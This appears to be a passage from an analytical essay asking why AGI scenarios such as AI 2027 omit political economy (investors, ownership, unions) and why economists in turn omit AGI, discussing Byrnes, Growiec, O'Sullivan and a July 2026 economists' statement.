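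Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, blames economics courses, which he argues teach habits that work for most subjects but mislead people about AGI. One habit is dividing everything productive into labour and capital. AGI would be a machine that somebody can own, but it could also learn new jobs, start companies and make plans, so neither category fits it well.

Byrnes also objects to the habit of looking for an equilibrium, the price at which supply meets demand. Economists know that a growing population does not push wages to zero, because newcomers create work as well as doing it, and that many products get cheaper as factories make more of them. AGI would be both a worker and a product. Suppose an AGI system earns $30 an hour and costs $20 an hour to build and run. Owners add more systems, new kinds of work keep the pay near $30, and larger factories cut the cost to $10. Adding systems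 is now more profitable than before, so Byrnes sees no point at which the owners would stop.

One reader replied that a market can balance at every moment and still grow, and that shortages of chips or electricity could slow the growth. That seems right, but it leaves much of Byrnes's argument intact, because growth could transform the economy before a lack of electricity stopped it.

He also complains that economists use GDP to measure change, although cheap technology can upend people's lives without adding much to GDP. His other complaint is that they focus on trade that benefits both sides and pay little attention to taking things by force, even though a country that gains from trading with another may gain more by conquering it. Of the habits he criticizes, this one is the most relevant to political economy, because a model that allows only voluntary exchange can't represent a coup or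 a confiscation.

Byrnes's evidence comes from conversations with economists and their published remarks, so it cannot separate the effect of economics training from the opinions of the people who choose to study economics. A survey of students before and after their first economics course would be a better test. Another reader pointed out that most academics doubt superintelligence is near, whatever they studied, and Byrnes agreed that many computer scientists have the same blind spot.

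### The difficulty of publishing

Economists who accept the premise may still struggle to get their work into journals. In *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*, economics professor Jakub Growiec describes trying to publish a paper he wrote with Klaus Prettner on extinction risk and economic growth. Seven journals rejected it without sending it to referees. One of them, the futures studies journal *Futures*, considered the topic outside its scope. Another journal sent the paper to referees, who complained that its probabilities of extinction were subjective.

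Growiec thinks journals prefer studies that use data, which keeps research on AI permanently behind. By the time economists understand the effects of one model, people are using a model two generations newer. In a comment elsewhere, he added that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and that editors avoid risk. His own set-up is unfamiliar because it divides production into physical action and information processing, whether people or machines do them, rather than into labour and capital.

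The paper's seven rejections are weak evidence of how journals treat work on ownership or political power. Leading economics journals reject most submissions, many without review. If each journal rejected 50 percent of papers without review, an ordinary paper would be rejected this way seven times in a row less than 1 percent of the time. At 80 percent, it would happen about 21 percent of the time. The paper was also about extinction, not ownership or political power. One referee complained that its definitions lacked "actionable technical or institutional implementation pathways", which is a request for more about institutions.

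Other work on transformative AI has been published. One reader told Growiec that he had got about ten papers on the subject through peer review after many rejections. The NBER conference produced *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume of sixteen studies on subjects including market structure, inequality and the concentration of power.

People may also leave the profession before writing anything for its journals. In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker names Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tamay Besiroglu as people who would otherwise have gone into academic economics. He wants economists to treat AI with the urgency they brought to the pandemic, and accepts that some of the resulting papers won't be great.

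These explanations show why economists write so little about AGI, but they help much less with why AI 2027 leaves out political economy. Its authors are not academic economists, fully accept the prospect of AGI and did not need a journal's approval, so they could have given OpenBrain impatient investors.

### Capitalism as the background

Some forecasters may leave out economic institutions because they expect them to stay the same. Kulveit criticizes economists for one such assumption, that property will remain secure. Whether this is a mistake depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. If a country has a 0.5 percent chance each year of a change that overturns its system of property, the chance of such a change is about 2 percent over four years and 31 percent over 75 years. GO-Science can reasonably ignore a 2 percent chance in a scenario for 2030, but 31 percent is too high to ignore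 when forecasting who will own the world in 2100. Advanced AI could also make the annual risk much higher.

Forecasters might instead believe that institutions could change but would react too late, as the argument behind AI 2027 implies. Readers can at least examine this reason, but it does not fit the two policy sets very well, because many of their futures unfold slowly enough for parliaments and courts to act.

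The writers also don't treat ownership as fixed. In Transformation Economy, GO-Science expects that America might nationalise its leading AI companies after 2030. But the writers give rather narrow reasons for companies losing their independence, mainly that governments want security or a lead over a rival. Stories in which workers win shares in the machines, or voters impose a tax that changes who owns them, are harder to find.

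### What can be measured

Computing power and test scores are numerical, unlike the balance of power between a company and its workers. The Centre for Future Generations considered many indicators for its scenarios but projected only two: the size of the largest training run and a score for how well AI does AI research.

Yet the first of these already contains an economic judgement about how investors will behave, although readers see only a growth rate. Training runs initially grow by a factor of 2.5 a year in the Centre's slowest scenario and 3.5 in its fastest, and growth fades more quickly in the slowest. The Centre explains that such growth relies heavily on rising investment, which would weaken if progress disappointed.

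Economists can also put numbers on many institutions. A standard measure of market concentration is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms. Five equal firms give 5 × 0.2², or 0.20. Two firms with 45 percent each and ten with 1 percent each give about 0.41. Similar scores exist for the risk that a government will seize private property, and statistical offices record union membership and tax revenue. These numbers don't predict what a parliament will do, but forecasters could use them to state a scenario's starting point.

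The Centre included other factors that are hard to measure. Nobody can reliably measure whether a very capable AI shares its developer's goals, but the Centre treated that as a yes-or-no question. It could have done the same for public ownership of the leading developer. This would have doubled the number of combinations to 1,024, but the Centre was going to discard most of them anyway. It left ownership out because it thought other factors mattered more, which is a judgement about political economy.

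### Imagining the end of capitalism

Some critics think ideology explains the omission. In *The Seeds of Time* (1994), the American literary critic Fredric Jameson wrote that people seemed to find it easier to imagine the ruin of the earth than the breakdown of late capitalism, perhaps because of some weakness in their imaginations. The usual version today is that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. The British writer Mark Fisher started from this idea in *Capitalist Realism* (2009), using the title phrase for a widespread feeling that capitalism is the only workable system and that nobody can imagine a coherent alternative. One of his examples is the film *Children of Men*, in which coffee chains stay open while humanity dies out.

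Jameson and Fisher were not writing about AI, but their observation that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism fits the race ending of AI 2027 very well. In that ending, share prices soar until the AI kills almost everyone. Capital in the 22nd Century also keeps inheritance and share ownership in place while almost everything else changes.

The remark fits less well on a closer look. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, borrowed it for the title of his essay on inequality after AGI, so he has evidently considered the idea. Mason and Carvalho describe the end of capitalism at length, one hopefully and the other with dread. Even Elon Musk, the world's richest person, has said that AI and robots will eventually make money irrelevant.

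Musk's prediction suggests a weakness other than a lack of imagination. Many people in the AI industry can imagine abundance without wages or prices, but they say little about how an economy of shareholders would get there or who would give up what. This omission is easier to demonstrate because readers can look for the missing steps.

### Who gains from predictions of superintelligence

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, thinks the omission serves a purpose. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he argues that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it, and that their predictions increase their power. If a company may be about to create humanity's last invention, investors can overlook its losses. If the invention might also kill everyone, the company can present itself as the responsible guardian that must get there first. Regulators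 then spend their time on hypothetical machines instead of warehouse workers whose movements are controlled by an algorithm, or moderators who have to view violent material to train AI filters.

O'Sullivan thinks a date for AGI five to twenty years away suits this purpose because it is close enough to justify huge investments and too distant for anyone to be held to it. He adds that the public carries much of the risk, because companies and their investors keep the gains if the breakthroughs arrive, while governments are left with much of the cost of energy-hungry infrastructure if they don't.

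His best evidence is the fight over OpenAI in November 2023. The board, whose legal duty was to a charitable mission, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it doubted his candour. Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. Most employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Microsoft had no formal control over the board, but it had the money and the computers, so a forecaster who relied only on OpenAI's charter would have got the result wrong.

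That episode shows that investors have power over AI companies, but not that people predict superintelligence to protect that power. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Some of O'Sullivan's other evidence is out of date. He cites an American executive order that put its strictest duties on future large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. He also points out that since the 1950s researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, but AI's rapid progress since 2024 makes those failed predictions a poorer guide.

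The larger difficulty is that having a motive to leave something out does not make the omission an error. A landlord who predicts rising rents has an interest in being believed, but rents may still rise. Whatever the forecaster's motive, a critic has to put the missing institution back and see whether the conclusion changes. Impatient investors could prevent the events of AI 2027, so leaving them out matters. If AI stops improving because it has run out of useful data, as in the Centre's "Plateau" scenario, adding a strong union would make little difference to that result.

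Sceptics have interests too. A company that sells AI to hospitals would rather its customers saw AI as an ordinary tool, and an academic who has built a reputation on AI's limits has something to lose if those limits disappear. O'Sullivan is right to ask who benefits from a prediction, but the answer is only a reason to check the prediction more carefully.

### The left's own absence

*Transformer*'s "The left is missing out on AI" argues that socialists, who might be expected to fill the gap, have mostly refused to take the technology seriously. It quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, all of which describe chatbots as devices that predict or rearrange words without understanding them. The article traces this view to the linguist Emily Bender, who argues that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. Better performance would not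 refute her claim, because it is about the nature of meaning, but many people who repeat it use it to predict what AI will be able to do.

Scenario writers often leave investors out when they consider what would happen if AI worked. The writer Cory Doctorow includes them in his political economy of AI. He argues that technology companies promote AI because they have to convince the stock market that they will keep growing, and that bosses will replace workers with systems that can't do the job. But Doctorow also calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", so he has no reason to ask what the same investors and managers would do with a system that worked.

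*Transformer* finds understandable reasons for the left's suspicion. The technology industry had spent years promoting cryptocurrencies, and its executives say AI might destroy the world even as they build it. Academics also hear less from optimists, many of whom have moved to companies with more computing power. Peer review is so slow that an academic paper on AI may be out of date by the time it appears.

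Some people on the left make the same complaint. After the American government's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, jodi7768 wrote in *Missing from the Future* that the public was being asked to choose between billionaires. The left was meanwhile busy with local campaigns against data centres, which the writer considered worthwhile but limited to arguments about the environment and the cost of living. The writer lists the choices as ignoring, refusing, adapting to, embracing, regulating or seizing AI, and expects that seizing it would take a revolution.

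The charge that the left is absent is too broad. Mason, Lovely, Timcke, Villarreal and Hart-Landsberg have all written about AI and capitalism, and *Transformer* itself makes an exception for Bernie Sanders and several other politicians. The left's absence would also be an odd explanation for gaps in other people's forecasts, since liberals and conservatives study property, taxes and monopoly too, and forecasters of any political view can recognize that a company needs money.

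### Economic forecasts without AGI

Economic forecasts leave out powerful AI at least as often as AI forecasts leave out political economy. Cunningham found very few economic forecasts that allowed for it. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists in June 2026, eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

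Disbelief in AGI explains some of this, but a forecaster can take AGI seriously and still publish a forecast that leaves it out. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 90 percent chance that growth in 2035 will be 2 percent and a 10 percent chance that AI will raise it to 15 percent. The median forecast is 2 percent, the same as if AGI were impossible. The average is 3.3 percent, which the economist doesn't expect in either case. A single published number therefore leaves out the possibility that matters most, which only a set of scenarios would show.

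Official forecasters have further reasons for caution. Many of their forecasts cover only a few years, their models depend on past data, and a finance ministry cannot easily plan a budget around a small chance of explosive growth. In June 2025, however, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart with two lines for a technological singularity, one in which people become enormously rich and one that ends in extinction. The chart attracted attention partly because central banks rarely publish such scenarios.

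The two omissions share some causes. AI forecasters and economists both tend to hold constant the subject they know less about, which is institutions for the forecasters and machines for the economists.

### The economists' letter of July 2026

That may be changing. On July 13, 2026, more than 200 people signed a statement that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as organisers and sixteen Nobel laureates as signatories. More than half of the signatories were economists, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026). Within days the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures.

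The statement clearly breaks with the resistance Cunningham described ten months earlier, though it says only that this "may" happen. It also treats institutions as something people must build, and asks for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI. KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, so some of the people who would have to accept guardrails agree, at least in general, that they should exist.

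Agreement on the details will be harder. Axios lists Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen among the signatories. Krugman has warned that AI could lead to oligarchy, while Cowen sees little danger of a demand shortage. They would probably design very different institutions. Korinek acknowledged that the profession had no plan, saying "We are driving in the fog" (Lichtenberg 2026, *We are driving in the fog*).

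AI companies are hiring economists. OpenAI and Anthropic have chief economists, who signed the statement, and Google DeepMind has Imas. Company economists can study how customers use AI with data that universities seldom get, and they work alongside people who take AGI for granted. But their employers have an interest in the results. Cunningham used to do economic research at OpenAI, and *Wired* reported in December 2025 that he had left after complaining of a tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope. A company economist can probably publish a forecast of high unemployment, as Anthropic's have done, but publishing one in which the employer's own market power was the problem would be harder.
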